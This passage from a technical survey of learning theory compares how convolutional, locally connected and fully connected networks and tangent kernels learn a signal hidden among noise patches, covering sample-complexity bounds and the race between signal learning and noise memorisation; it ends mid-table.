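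This gives Theorem 1 of Karp and colleagues. For all sufficiently large $k$, the network can be trained to a test error of at most 0.01 with a number of examples, a number of steps and an inverse learning rate that are each polynomial in $k$. The probability of failure is smaller than any inverse power of $k$. In their simulation with $k=1000$ and $d=10$, the test accuracy rose with the ratio $b/(w\cdot\mu)$. The ratio is the relevant quantity because doubling both the filter and the threshold doubles the output and leaves every prediction unchanged.

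The learning rate can also determine whether a network learns a threshold. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied a related task in which each patch is a single number. An input has $d$ Gaussian numbers, with a signal of $+\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ added to one of them at a random position. Their network learns a threshold and two output weights, one for positive responses and one for negative responses. Karp and colleagues fix these weights at +1 and −1. Ahn and colleagues analysed a simplified model of the early phase of training. If the learning rate is below $8\pi/d^2$, the threshold ends within order $1/d^2$ of zero. Above that value, the sum of the two output weights repeatedly overshoots zero, and each swing pushes the threshold further up until it reaches a constant size. For $d=200$ the critical learning rate is about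 0.0006, and their experiments with the actual network show a sharp change there.

Ahn and colleagues say that earlier theory, including Karp and colleagues' work, does not explain why large steps are necessary in this task. Karp and colleagues prove that the threshold rises even with very small steps, so not every network of this type requires large ones. The two networks differ in whether the output weights change, and Ahn and colleagues' simplified model covers only the start of training.

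### Why the tangent kernel fails

For $m$ filters with random starting values $w_1^{(0)},\dots,w_m^{(0)}$, the tangent kernel of this network gives predictors of the form

$$h(x)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j\cdot x^{(i)})\,\mathbf 1\!\left[\,|w_j^{(0)}\cdot x^{(i)}|\ge b_j\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a gate, and only patches that meet the condition enter the sum. Training adjusts the vectors $v_j$, but the gates depend on the random filters. Theorem 2 assumes $\sigma^2=1/d$, a constant number of filters $m$ and sufficiently large $k$. With probability at least 0.999 over the random filters, the error is then at least 10% for every choice of the $v_j$ and even of the thresholds $b_j$, so more data or a better training method would not bring it below 10%.

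A random filter barely distinguishes the signal from noise. A random unit vector has an inner product of size about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\mu$, and its response to a noise patch has standard deviation $\sigma$, which is also $1/\sqrt d$ here. A typical random filter therefore responds about as strongly to the signal as to a typical noise patch. For $k=1000$, the condition $\sigma^2=1/d$ gives $d\approx21$. If we set the filter's gate so that the signal just gets through, about 32% of the noise patches get through too. Even with the ideal choice $v=\mu$, these 320 or so patches add noise with a standard deviation of about 4 to a signal of 1, and the predictor errs on about 40% of examples. The trained network uses its learned filter for the gate as well, and a filter aligned with $\mu$ responds 4.6 times as strongly to the signal as to a typical noise patch.

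### Images on noisy backgrounds

To find out whether real networks show the same difference, Karp and colleagues made datasets from CIFAR-10. They shrank each photograph to 16 by 16 pixels, placed it on a 32 by 32 background, and varied the strength of the background. For three datasets, they placed the photograph at random on either Gaussian noise or a plant photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. For the fourth, they put a vehicle in one random corner and animals in the other three, so the background contained objects irrelevant to the task. They trained a 10-layer WideResNet, a standard convolutional network, and its finite-width tangent kernel. The table gives accuracy at the strongest background as a percentage of accuracy with no background noise.

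| Task | Background | WideResNet | Its tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Plant photographs | 98.97 | 69.75 |
| Four types of vehicle | Animals in the other corners | 97.25 | 76.37 |
| Animals or vehicles | Plant photographs | 99.79 | 92.81 |
| Animals or vehicles | Gaussian noise | 96.83 | 85.54 |

The kernel sometimes starts from a lower accuracy, which these percentages do not show. In the last row, the network fell from 94.7% to 91.7% and the kernel from 89.9% to 76.9%. The movement of the photograph explains little of the gap. With the photograph always in the same corner, the network still fell from 94.4% to 92.9% and the kernel from 92.0% to 80.0%.

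Theorem 2 covers only kernels with a constant number of filters, so a wide enough kernel might still cope with the noise. Karp and colleagues tested this by placing MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels on Gaussian backgrounds of 42 by 42. Without noise, a small network with two convolutional layers performed about as well as its kernel. As the noise grew, the kernel's accuracy fell much more than the network's, even when the kernel was 50 to 100 times wider than the network. The infinite-width kernel also lost accuracy in a test on a subset of 20,000 digits. These results are evidence that the weakness extends beyond the theorem, but they do not show whether wide kernels are unable to represent a good classifier or need more examples to find one.

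The experiments also don't show directly that the WideResNet succeeds by thresholding. Karp and colleagues found that, as the network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, fewer of its units responded to each image on average. Thresholding would produce this pattern, but so could other changes in the network.

### How far the result reaches

The kernel fails because its features are fixed, and other kernel methods can avoid this failure. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, repeated two of the noisy-background tasks with a kernel that adapts to the data. The method fits a convolutional kernel and computes the gradient of the fitted predictor with respect to each patch. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives a matrix $M$ that shows which directions within a patch matter most to the predictor.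 The method then replaces every inner product $x\cdot z$ between patches in the kernel with $x^\top Mz$, fits again, and repeats. If the first predictor is even slightly more sensitive along the signal than elsewhere, the new kernel amplifies the signal relative to the noise.

This method, which trains no network by gradient descent, far outperformed the fixed tangent kernel at high noise, on both digits and simple black-and-white bars. Learning features in several layers improved results on the digits by up to 5%.

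The benefit of learning features was much smaller on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, Beaglehole and colleagues report 67.7% accuracy for the fixed kernel, 68.0% for the adaptive one and 64.9% for a trained network with three convolutional layers. On street-view house numbers, the fixed kernel reached 81.4%, the adaptive one 87.3% (with several layers of learned features) and the trained network 84.5%. Noisy backgrounds therefore exaggerate the advantage of learned features. When the object fills the image, the difference can be small or even favour the fixed kernel.

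Karp and colleagues did not try to prove a limitation that applies to all kernels, because this is known to be extremely hard for classification. A comparable result for regression, where the learner must match exact values and not only signs, would be easier to prove but weaker.

Theorem 2 also requires $\sigma^2=1/d$, a condition Theorem 1 does not need. Together with $\sigma=\log k/\sqrt k$, this forces $d=k/\log^2k$, which is about 21 numbers per patch for $k=1000$ and 118 for $k=10{,}000$. Karp and colleagues expect that a higher noise level relative to $1/d$ would require a different proof for the kernel.

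The assumptions of Theorem 1 favour the network. The activation has the right shape for the task, and the same filter is used for positive and negative responses. The network's patches line up exactly with the data's patches, and the signal patch contains no noise. Karp and colleagues list relaxing the first three of these conditions as future work, along with non-Gaussian noise and deeper networks.

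The use of new examples at every step matters most for questions about generalisation, because the network is never trained on the same example twice and so cannot memorise any. Lahoti and colleagues point out that it also makes the comparison about what each method can represent, not how many examples each one needs. Karp and colleagues show only that a polynomial number of examples is enough for the network, without giving the exponent.

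## How many examples fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks need

Lahoti and colleagues supplied the missing exponents by proving how the number of examples needed grows with $k$ and $d$ for each of the three architectures, in the version of the many-patch model where every patch contains noise. Their lower bounds use a symmetry of gradient descent, an idea that Andrew Ng used in 2004 to compare forms of logistic regression and that Li and colleagues applied to neural networks.

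### Why gradient descent cannot use the patch layout

Write $D=kd$ for the total number of inputs and $A$ for the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per hidden unit. Let $U$ be a rotation of the whole input space, meaning a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles (reflections count too). Now compare two training runs of a fully connected network. The first uses the original images and starts from the weights $A$. The second replaces every image $x$ with $Ux$ and starts from $AU^\top$. The argument has three steps:

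1. The two networks start with identical outputs. A fully connected network uses its input only through the products $Ax$, and $AU^\top Ux=Ax$.
2. Training keeps them matched. The gradient for $A$ is a sum over training examples, and each term is a column of error signals times the row $x_i^\top$. Rotating the images multiplies this gradient by $U^\top$, just as it multiplied the weights. If the first network has weights $A_t$ after $t$ steps, the second has $A_tU^\top$, and their outputs still agree.
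3. The second starting point is exactly as likely as the first. When the entries of $A$ are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, $AU^\top$ has the same distribution as $A$.

So if we start from ordinary random weights and both train and test on rotated images, the expected error is the same as without the rotation. Li and colleagues call a training procedure with this property orthogonally equivariant. The later layers are the same in both runs, so the argument holds for any depth and width, provided the first layer is fully connected.

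A random rotation makes each number in an input a mixture of all $D$ original numbers, so the patches are lost and a photograph of a cat looks like static. Since the network learns rotated inputs as well as the originals, it needs at least as many examples as a learner who faces the same task under an unknown rotation. Information theory gives lower bounds on how many examples that learner needs.

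Li and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which each input has one nonzero number, in a random position, and that number is the label, +1 or −1. This is the signal-noise model with one number per patch and no noise. Because inner products determine a set of vectors up to rotation, the prediction of an equivariant procedure on a new input can depend only on its inner products with the training inputs. After fewer than $D/2$ examples, at least half of the positions are still unseen. A new input in an unseen position has inner product zero with every training input, whichever label it carries, so the prediction is a guess and the overall error is at least 25%. For $D=3072$, getting the error below 25% therefore takes more than 1,500 examples, while a convolutional network with a single weight could learn the rule from one.

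The argument fails at its first step for convolutional networks, because no change to the filter can restore the old responses after a rotation that mixes patches.

### Two earlier separations, on data unlike images

The main task of Li and colleagues has Gaussian inputs and, as described earlier, a label that depends on which half of the coordinates has the larger sum of squares. Because $(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2=4ab$, a rotation that mixes the halves turns the label into the sign of $u\cdot v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two halves of the input. Rotating the second half as well gives a family of tasks whose label is the sign of $u\cdot Vv$, where $V$ can be any rotation of $D/2$ dimensions. $V$ has about $D^2/8$ free parameters, or 1.2 million when $D=3072$. The inputs carry no information about $V$, because Gaussian noise looks the same after any rotation. Each label gives at most one bit, so an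 equivariant procedure needs a number of examples of order $D^2$. A suitable two-layer convolutional network needs only a constant number, however large $D$ is.

Because rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, this one task is hard for every equivariant procedure. An older technique shows only that every way of training a fully connected network has some task on which it does badly, and the hard task for one learning rate might be easy for another. Li and colleagues also trained networks on 32 by 32 pixel colour images, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. The convolutional networks consistently did better, both on Gaussian images and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

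This comparison does not separate the effect of small filters from that of weight sharing. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, added locally connected networks in order to do so. Their inputs are again Gaussian, and the target (apart from a cap on its size) is a number, not a class:

$$h(x)=\frac{4}{D}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{D/4}(x_{2i-1}^2-x_{2i}^2)\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=D/4+1}^{D/2}(x_{2i-1}^2-x_{2i}^2)\Big).$$

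In each pair of neighbouring inputs, the first counts positively and the second negatively. A locally connected network has separate first-layer weights for each pair, so swapping the two numbers within any pair, in every image, leaves its expected performance unchanged. It therefore has to learn separately, for each of the $D/2$ pairs, which number counts positively, and this takes on the order of $D$ examples. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every pair, so it has to learn this only once. Wang and Wu prove that about $\log^2D$ examples are enough for a convolutional network and about $D$ for a locally connected one, while a fully connected network needs at least on the order of $D^2$.

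Their upper bounds apply to the weights that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on weight size. They do not show that gradient descent finds these weights. Lahoti and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because an advantage that requires an impractically slow method might disappear with practical ones. They also want both sides of the comparison to concern equivariant procedures, since a procedure without the symmetry might need fewer examples for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

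Their objection that such data look nothing like images applies to both tasks. Every input number affects the label, and an interaction between two halves of the input makes the tasks hard for a fully connected network. Neither task has a quantity like $k$ that would show how the advantage grows as the decisive region becomes a smaller part of the image.

### Three architectures on the signal-noise model

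In the signal-noise model, the number of patches $k$ controls how small a part of the image decides the label. Lahoti and colleagues set the signal's length to 1. Their three networks each have $k$ hidden units and use the soft threshold, and they aim for a small constant squared error between the output and the label.

The next table gives the results without constants and logarithms. The last column shows their values for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels split into patches of 8 by 8, so $k=16$ and $d=192$, with $\sigma=1$.

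| Network | Changes to the data that do not affect learning | Examples | For $k=16$, $d=192$, $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Any rotation of all $kd$ numbers | At least $\sigma^2k^2d$ | 49,152 |
| Locally connected | A different rotation in each patch; reordering the patches | At least $\sigma^2kd$; $\sigma^2k(k+d)$ are enough | 3,072; 3,328 |
| Convolutional | The same rotation in every patch; reordering the patches | $\sigma^2(k+d)$ are enough | 208 |

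The fully connected network needs about 15 times as many examples as are enough for the locally connected network, which in turn needs about 15 times as many as are enough for the convolutional network. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the first factor to having to learn which inputs belong to which patch, and the second to having to learn the same signal again in every position.

The lower bounds 49,152 and 3,072 come from the task, which contains $k$ unknown directions, one for each position of the signal. Each direction has $kd$ unknown components for a fully connected network and $d$ for a locally connected one. The bounds equal the numbers of weights in the two networks, but they aren't derived by counting weights.

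### Why the lower bounds hold

We start with the fully connected network. As before, $\mu_t$ is the vector with $\mu$ in patch $t$ and zeros elsewhere. An unknown rotation sends $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ to $k$ unknown directions, and we know only that they are orthogonal to one another.

Suppose the learner already knows every rotated direction except the first, and which position each example came from. This can only make learning easier. The learner could then generate the examples from the other $k-1$ positions itself, so they add no information. About $n/k$ examples remain, and the missing direction could still lie anywhere in a space of $kd-k+1$ dimensions. Learning the original task therefore requires solving $k$ nearly independent problems, each with about $n/k$ examples.

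Each of these problems amounts to estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Averaging $y_ix_i$ over $m$ examples gives the true direction, of length 1, plus noise of length about $\sigma\sqrt{kd/m}$, which is small only if $m$ is well above $\sigma^2kd$. Lahoti and colleagues show that no other method does fundamentally better, using Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can identify one of many candidates from random data. At least $e^{0.15kd}$ candidate directions are far apart from one another, and each example carries at most $1/(2\sigma^2)$ units of information for telling two of them apart, so the number of examples must be of order $\sigma^2kd$ for each position and $\sigma^2k^2d$ in total.

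A network with a small error might not contain a good estimate of the direction, so one more step is needed. The proof assumes that the learned threshold $b$ is at least 0.01. Some hidden unit must then have an inner product of at least 0.005 with the true direction, because otherwise the signal would not pass the threshold. This match is very weak, but we can improve it by training on many separate datasets and averaging the matching weight vectors. Equivariance makes their errors point in uniformly random directions, so the errors cancel.

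For locally connected networks, we can only rotate within patches, but we can rotate each patch by a different amount, which gives every position its own unrelated signal. A locally connected network learns this dataset, in which the cat looks completely different in each part of the picture, as well as it learns the original. Knowing the signal in $k-1$ positions doesn't help to find the signal in the last, so the $k$ problems are independent. Each position still has about $n/k$ examples, but only $d$ unknown components, so the total number of examples needed is of order $\sigma^2kd$.

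A convolutional network with one filter keeps its performance only if every patch undergoes the same rotation. The network then has to learn only one unknown direction in $d$ dimensions, and every example helps to find it.

### How two gradient steps find the signal

For the upper bounds, Lahoti and colleagues analyse a two-step training procedure. It uses a different half of the data ($m=n/2$ examples) for each step and rescales every filter to length 1 after each update.

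The first step starts from tiny random weights and a threshold of zero. The network's output is then almost zero for every example, so the gradient is close to a plain average of the patches multiplied by their labels. For the convolutional network, the filter becomes proportional to approximately

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\sum_{j=1}^k x_i^{(j)}=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac km}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a vector of $d$ standard Gaussian numbers. In a locally connected network, the filter for one position meets the signal in only one example in $k$, and it becomes proportional to about $\mu/k+(\sigma/\sqrt m)\,\epsilon$. The length of $\epsilon$ is about $\sqrt d$, so the cosine of the angle between the filter and $\mu$ is

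$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2kd/m}}\ \text{(convolutional)},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2k^2d/m}}\ \text{(locally connected)}.$$

The two expressions agree when the locally connected network has $k$ times as many examples.

The match is still poor, but good enough to tell the signal patch from the noise patches. Before the second step, the procedure sets the threshold between the typical response to noise and the response to the signal. The $k-1$ noise patches then contribute nothing to the gradient, so the second step averages only signal patches. For the convolutional network, the remaining noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$.

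In an example with $k=16$, $d=192$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the convolutional network uses 40 examples, 20 for each step. After the first step, its filter has a cosine of about 0.63 with $\mu$. The response is therefore about 0.63 to a signal patch and about 0.1 to a noise patch, so a threshold of 0.35 separates them almost perfectly. After the second step, the cosine is about 0.96. The locally connected network needs 640 examples to do as well, because each of its 16 filters needs 20 examples with the signal in its patch in each half of the data.

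In the theorem, the final cosine is at least 0.96 for the locally connected network and the squared error is below 0.0025. The term $k$ in $\sigma^2(k+d)$ is unexpected, because the signal has only $d$ unknown numbers. Lahoti and colleagues regard it as a product of their analysis, though they say efficient algorithms may really need the extra examples. The term has little effect when $d$, the number of values in a patch, is much larger than $k$, the number of patches. When $k$ is much larger than $d$, however, the proved savings from locality and from weight sharing are each a factor of about $d$, not $k$.

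Mori and Weber found a much smaller benefit from locality in their model, in which one network learns to imitate another. They kept the number of positions fixed, let the number $d$ of values per position grow, and gave a convolutional network a filter that spans more positions than the filter it has to imitate. The longer filter raised the number of examples needed only from order $d$ to order $d\log d$. A filter that is too long can fit the target equally well in several shifted versions. Training stalls at a compromise between them until small random differences in the initial weights, of size about $1/\sqrt d$, grow large enough to favour one. Because the differences grow exponentially, this takes time proportional to $\log d$. The result is consistent with the factor of about $k$ in the signal-noise model, because a factor of $k$ is a constant when the number of positions is fixed.

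Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, derived bounds from the size of the filters, without following a training algorithm. They found that some kinds of weight sharing other than convolution can give a similar guarantee, and that small filters improve generalisation but limit what a network can express. These guarantees concern the gap between training and test error, so they do not show whether a network can fit the data. On signal-noise data, sharing weights helps only if the shared weights are applied to the same signal in every position.

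### Which training procedures have the symmetry

The lower bounds apply to any equivariant procedure, however long it runs, so it matters which procedures qualify. Li and colleagues list common choices for fully connected networks:

| Choice | Symmetric under every rotation | Symmetric only under reordering inputs and flipping signs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, with or without momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |
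| Initial weights of the first layer | Independent Gaussian | Independent, from any one symmetric distribution |
| Penalty on the weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values, or of other powers |

A procedure has the full symmetry only if every choice is in the first column. Adam and AdaGrad lack the full symmetry because they use a separate step size for each weight, and a rotation mixes the weights.

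A weaker version of the argument uses only the symmetry under reordering the inputs, which still hides which pixels are neighbours. Li and colleagues consider a row of $D$ black pixels with two white ones, which are either adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any procedure with this weaker symmetry needs at least $D/10$ examples to tell the two cases apart with an expected error below 25%. A two-layer convolutional network finds the exact rule from nine examples with probability 99%. The gap is therefore of order $D$ rather than $D^2$.

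Neither of Lahoti and colleagues' lower bounds covers Adam, because the proofs require training to be equivariant to rotations of the whole input or of each patch. Wang and Wu's bound for locally connected networks holds for both SGD and Adam, because its proof uses only swaps within pairs, but their bound for fully connected networks holds only for SGD. The quadratic lower bounds therefore don't apply to fully connected networks trained with Adam, but this doesn't show that these networks need fewer examples with Adam.

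Data augmentation and pretraining, both common practices, remove the symmetry in a more useful way. Training on randomly shifted copies of each image gives a fully connected network information about which pixels are neighbours, because a shift depends on the layout of the image. Mori and Weber cite a 2026 result by Waber and colleagues, in which such augmentation reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches, as weight sharing does. Pretraining replaces the Gaussian starting weights with weights that already reflect the structure of images. These lower bounds therefore do not apply to the augmented and pretrained fully connected networks of Bachmann and colleagues.

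### The threshold, the noise level and the constants

The upper bounds apply to one specially designed procedure and give no guarantee for ordinary training, such as training a ReLU network for hundreds of passes over the data. The two-step procedure uses fixed thresholds calculated in advance from $k$ and $d$, whereas the network of Karp and colleagues learns its thresholds. The soft threshold also makes the first step easy to analyse, because the network is linear while $b=0$.

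The lower bound for fully connected networks assumes a final threshold of at least 0.01, but the procedure for locally connected networks ends with a threshold of 0.0001. Strictly, the theorem does not cover a fully connected network trained with the locally connected network's thresholds. This is probably easy to fix, since a threshold of 0.01 would barely change a response of about 0.96.

All the bounds use the squared difference between the output and the label as the error. A network that outputs 0.5 or −0.5, always with the correct sign, classifies every image correctly, but its squared error is 0.25, a hundred times the target error. The lower bounds apply to the number of examples needed for accurate outputs, and a network might need fewer to get the signs right.

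The condition on the noise level is the most restrictive. All the theorems except the lower bound for locally connected networks assume that $\sigma$ is at most about $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithms. The worked example uses $\sigma=1$, which is far outside this range. At that noise level, summing the ideal filter's responses misclassifies 40% of images, and even the best possible classifier misclassifies more than a third. The example therefore shows only how the formulas scale. With $\sigma=1/\sqrt k$, the orders for the same image become $kd=3{,}072$ for the fully connected network, $k+d=208$ for the locally connected one and $1+d/k=13$ for the convolutional one.

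The proofs also include a factor of 2 and a logarithm, which raise the number of examples that are enough at $\sigma=1$ from 3,328 to about 53,000 for the locally connected network, and from 208 to about 3,300 for the convolutional one. The lower bound for fully connected networks is much smaller than $\sigma^2k^2d$, because its proof uses at least a million separate training datasets to improve the weak match, which makes the constant in front less than one millionth. The theorems therefore establish how the requirements grow when $k$ and $d$ are very large, but they do not prove a gap for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

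Read literally, the proofs of the upper bounds require $100\,\sigma\sqrt{k\ln^3(kd)}\le1$. For the example image this means $\sigma\le0.00011$, which makes a noise patch about 1/650 as long as the signal. With so little noise, the number of examples needed depends mostly on how often the signal appears in each position. The formal bound for the locally connected network therefore never falls below $80k\ln(kd)$, or about 10,300 examples here, while the minimum of the bound for the convolutional network is 10.

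Under the same condition, the summed noise of all $k$ patches is less than a hundredth of the signal. A linear convolutional network, which has no threshold, could then classify almost every image correctly once its filter matched $\mu$. The threshold in the two-step procedure therefore only reduces the number of examples needed to find $\mu$. In the setting of Karp and colleagues, the noise is strong enough to make every linear convolutional network fail.

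## Learning the signal or memorising the noise: the two-patch analysis

In the results so far, the network has little chance to memorise its training examples, because Karp and colleagues draw new examples at every step and the procedure of Lahoti and colleagues takes two steps, each on its own half of the data. Cao and colleagues instead let gradient descent reuse the same $n$ examples until the training loss is as small as desired, and then work out what the filters have learned. The outcome depends on $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$, where $q$ is the power in the activation. When this number is well above 1, the network fits the examples by learning the signal $\mu$ and predicts almost perfectly, but when it is well below 1, the network memorises the noise vectors of its training examples and its test loss stays large.

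### What a filter consists of

The network has $m$ filters that vote for class +1 and $m$ that vote for class −1:

$$f(x)=F_{+1}(x)-F_{-1}(x),\qquad F_j(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[\phi(w_{j,r}\cdot y\mu)+\phi(w_{j,r}\cdot\xi)\big],\qquad \phi(z)=\max(0,z)^q.$$

The power $q$ is greater than 2, and the index $j$ is +1 or −1. Training changes only the filters, whose entries start as independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The vote weights stay at $+1/m$ and $-1/m$.

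Since gradient descent only adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, training can move it in just $n+1$ directions, those of $\mu$ and $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$. After any number of steps, a filter of class $j$ is therefore

$$w=w^{(0)}+j\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. Each filter has its own coefficients, which all start at zero. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures signal learning, and the coefficients $\rho_i$ measure noise memorisation. Because each term is divided by the squared length of its vector and the noise is orthogonal to $\mu$, $\gamma$ is exactly how much training has changed the filter's response to $j\mu$. Similarly, $\rho_i$ is the change in its response to $\xi_i$, apart from the small interference between noise vectors described earlier.

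Earlier proofs tracked the responses $w\cdot\mu$ and $w\cdot\xi_i$ directly. The coefficients are easier to handle because each one only increases or only decreases throughout training, whereas $w\cdot\xi_i$ can rise and fall as the filter picks up noise from other examples.

### How the coefficients grow

With $g_i=1/(1+e^{y_if(x_i)})$ as before, one step of gradient descent changes the coefficients of a filter as follows:

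$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma+\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,\phi'(w\cdot y_i\mu)\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2,$$

$$\rho_i\leftarrow\rho_i+j\,y_i\,\frac{\eta}{nm}\,g_i\,\phi'(w\cdot\xi_i)\,\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2.$$

The factor $\eta/(nm)$ is the learning rate divided by $n$, because the loss averages over examples, and by $m$, because the output averages over filters. The factor $g_i$ is near 1/2 while the network's output is near zero. The squared lengths appear because adding a multiple of a vector to a filter changes the filter's response to that vector in proportion to the vector's squared length.

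The factor $\phi'(z)=q\max(0,z)^{q-1}$ makes a filter's response to a patch grow faster as it gets larger. With $q=3$, a response of 0.01 gives $\phi'=0.0003$ and a response of 0.1 gives $\phi'=0.03$, so a tenfold stronger response brings a hundredfold larger update.

The signs determine which coefficients can become large. A filter of class +1 moves towards the noise vectors of positive examples and away from those of negative ones. The movement away stops when the response reaches zero, where $\phi'$ is also zero, so the negative coefficients stay small. The signal update is positive for both classes, but it only helps a filter that starts with the right sign. A class +1 filter with $w\cdot\mu>0$ responds to the signal patches of positive examples, and its response grows. If it starts with $w\cdot\mu<0$, it responds to the signal patches of negative examples, and training shrinks that response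 towards zero. Roughly half of the filters start with the right sign, so even a modest $m$ is enough to include some of them.

### The race between signal and noise

Cao and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, all responses are so small that every $g_i$ stays near a constant, and the coefficients hardly affect one another. A simplified calculation then gives the main result. Take a class +1 filter with a positive response $z=w\cdot\mu$ to the signal and a positive response $u=w\cdot\xi_i$ to the noise of one positive example. Set $g_i=1/2$, let half of the examples be positive, and replace $\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2$ with $\sigma^2d$. The updates become

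$$z\leftarrow z+\frac{\eta q\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{4m}\,z^{q-1},\qquad u\leftarrow u+\frac{\eta q\,\sigma^2d}{2nm}\,u^{q-1}.$$

Both have the form $z\leftarrow z+a z^{q-1}$. For small steps this is close to the differential equation $dz/dt=az^{q-1}$, whose solution from a starting value $z_0$ is

$$z(t)=z_0\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)^{-1/(q-2)},\qquad T=\frac{1}{(q-2)\,a\,z_0^{\,q-2}}.$$

The response hardly changes for a long time and then shoots up. For $q=3$ it has doubled at half of $T$, has grown tenfold at 90% of $T$, and would become infinite at $T$, which we can call the take-off time. The random starting weights give responses of about $\sigma_0\lVert\mu\rVert$ to the signal and $\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt d$ to a noise vector. Substituting these values gives

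$$T_{\text{signal}}\approx\frac{4}{q(q-2)}\cdot\frac{m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\lVert\mu\rVert^q},\qquad T_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{2}{q(q-2)}\cdot\frac{nm}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}(\sigma\sqrt d)^q},$$

$$\frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}}\approx\frac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{SNR}^q.$$

The learning rate, the number of filters and the initial scale all cancel. The factor $n$ remains because the training examples share $\mu$ but each has its own noise. All the positive examples push a class +1 filter along $\mu$, while only example $i$ pushes it appreciably along $\xi_i$, with a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss. The 1/2 is there because the negative examples do not activate this filter. Two of the $q$ factors of SNR come from the squared lengths in the updates. The other $q-2$ come from the starting responses, which are larger for longer patches.

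For $q=3$ and $n=1000$, the boundary $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3=1$ is at an SNR of 0.1, where the norm of the signal patch is a tenth of that of a noise patch. The simplified equations give the following results on either side of the boundary.

| SNR | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ | First to take off | Lead | Growth of the other response by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | Noise | 16 times sooner | Signal: 1.07 times its starting value |
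| 0.1 | 1 | Noise | 2 times sooner | Signal: 2 times |
| 0.2 | 8 | Signal | 4 times sooner | Noise: 1.33 times |
| 0.5 | 125 | Signal | 62 times sooner | Noise: 1.02 times |

With the factor of 1/2, the two take-off times are equal at an SNR of about 0.13. The ratio of the times depends on the cube of the SNR, so a modest difference in SNR has a large effect. For the same reason, a signal half as strong takes eight times as many examples to learn.

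A larger $q$ raises the SNR boundary because the noise's larger starting value matters more. With $n=1000$ and $q=4$, the boundary is about 0.18. At $q=2$, just outside the range Cao and colleagues analyse, growth is exponential and the starting values affect the take-off times only logarithmically. Huang and colleagues show that the boundary is then at $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\approx1$, or an SNR of about 0.03 for 1,000 examples. They chose $q=2$ because they expect it to imitate a ReLU network in which both layers train.

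The same race explains a result about graph networks, which average each example with its neighbours in a graph. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Provably Benefit from Structural Information*, found that this averaging widens the range in which the network learns the signal by a factor of about $\sqrt D^{\,q-2}$, where $D$ is the expected number of neighbours. Averaging $D$ noise vectors divides the starting response to noise by $\sqrt D$, which accounts for the $q-2$ factors of $\sqrt D$. Averaging does not improve the other two factors of SNR, because each noise vector now appears in about $D$ examples, which together push the filters in its direction.

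### Why the early leader stays ahead

Once one response has grown large, the outputs grow, the factors $g_i$ fall towards zero, and the approximation $g_i=1/2$ no longer holds. The second stage of the proof has to show that the smaller response cannot catch up during the long period in which the loss falls towards zero.

The simplified equations suggest why it cannot. Suppose that $g_i$ is the same for all examples, as is roughly true when the signal wins. A smaller $g_i$ then slows both responses by the same factor, so the earlier solution still holds if we replace the number of steps with the sum of $g_i$ over the steps. The winner's response would become infinite when this sum reached the winner's take-off time, so the sum never passes that value, however long training runs. The loser therefore stays near the value in the last column of the table.

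The proof of Cao and colleagues does not assume equal $g_i$. When the signal has won, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference network whose filters are the initial ones plus a large multiple of $j\mu$. This network fits the training data through the signal.
2. Show that each step of gradient descent brings the weights closer to the reference. With $L$ as the current training loss and $\epsilon$ as the target, the squared distance falls by at least $(2q-1)\eta L-\eta\epsilon$. This step uses the fact that the output scales as the $q$-th power of the weights.
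3. Since the squared distance cannot become negative, the sum of the training losses over the second stage is at most of order $m^3/(\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$, up to logarithms.
4. The factor $g_i$ is never larger than the loss on example $i$, so the sum of all the remaining $g_i$ is limited too. In the noise updates, each $g_i$ multiplies a tiny response raised to the power $q-1$. The noise coefficients therefore at most double their earlier bound.

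The last step requires sufficiently small initial weights, which is one reason for an upper limit on $\sigma_0$. When noise memorisation dominates, the same argument applies with a reference network built from the training noise vectors, and the signal coefficient stays at roughly its initial scale $\sigma_0\lVert\mu\rVert$.

### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues state the signal learning result in Theorem 4.3 and the noise memorisation result in Theorem 4.4. Both hold with probability at least $1-1/d$ for any target $\epsilon>0$. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

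| | Theorem 4.3 | Theorem 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
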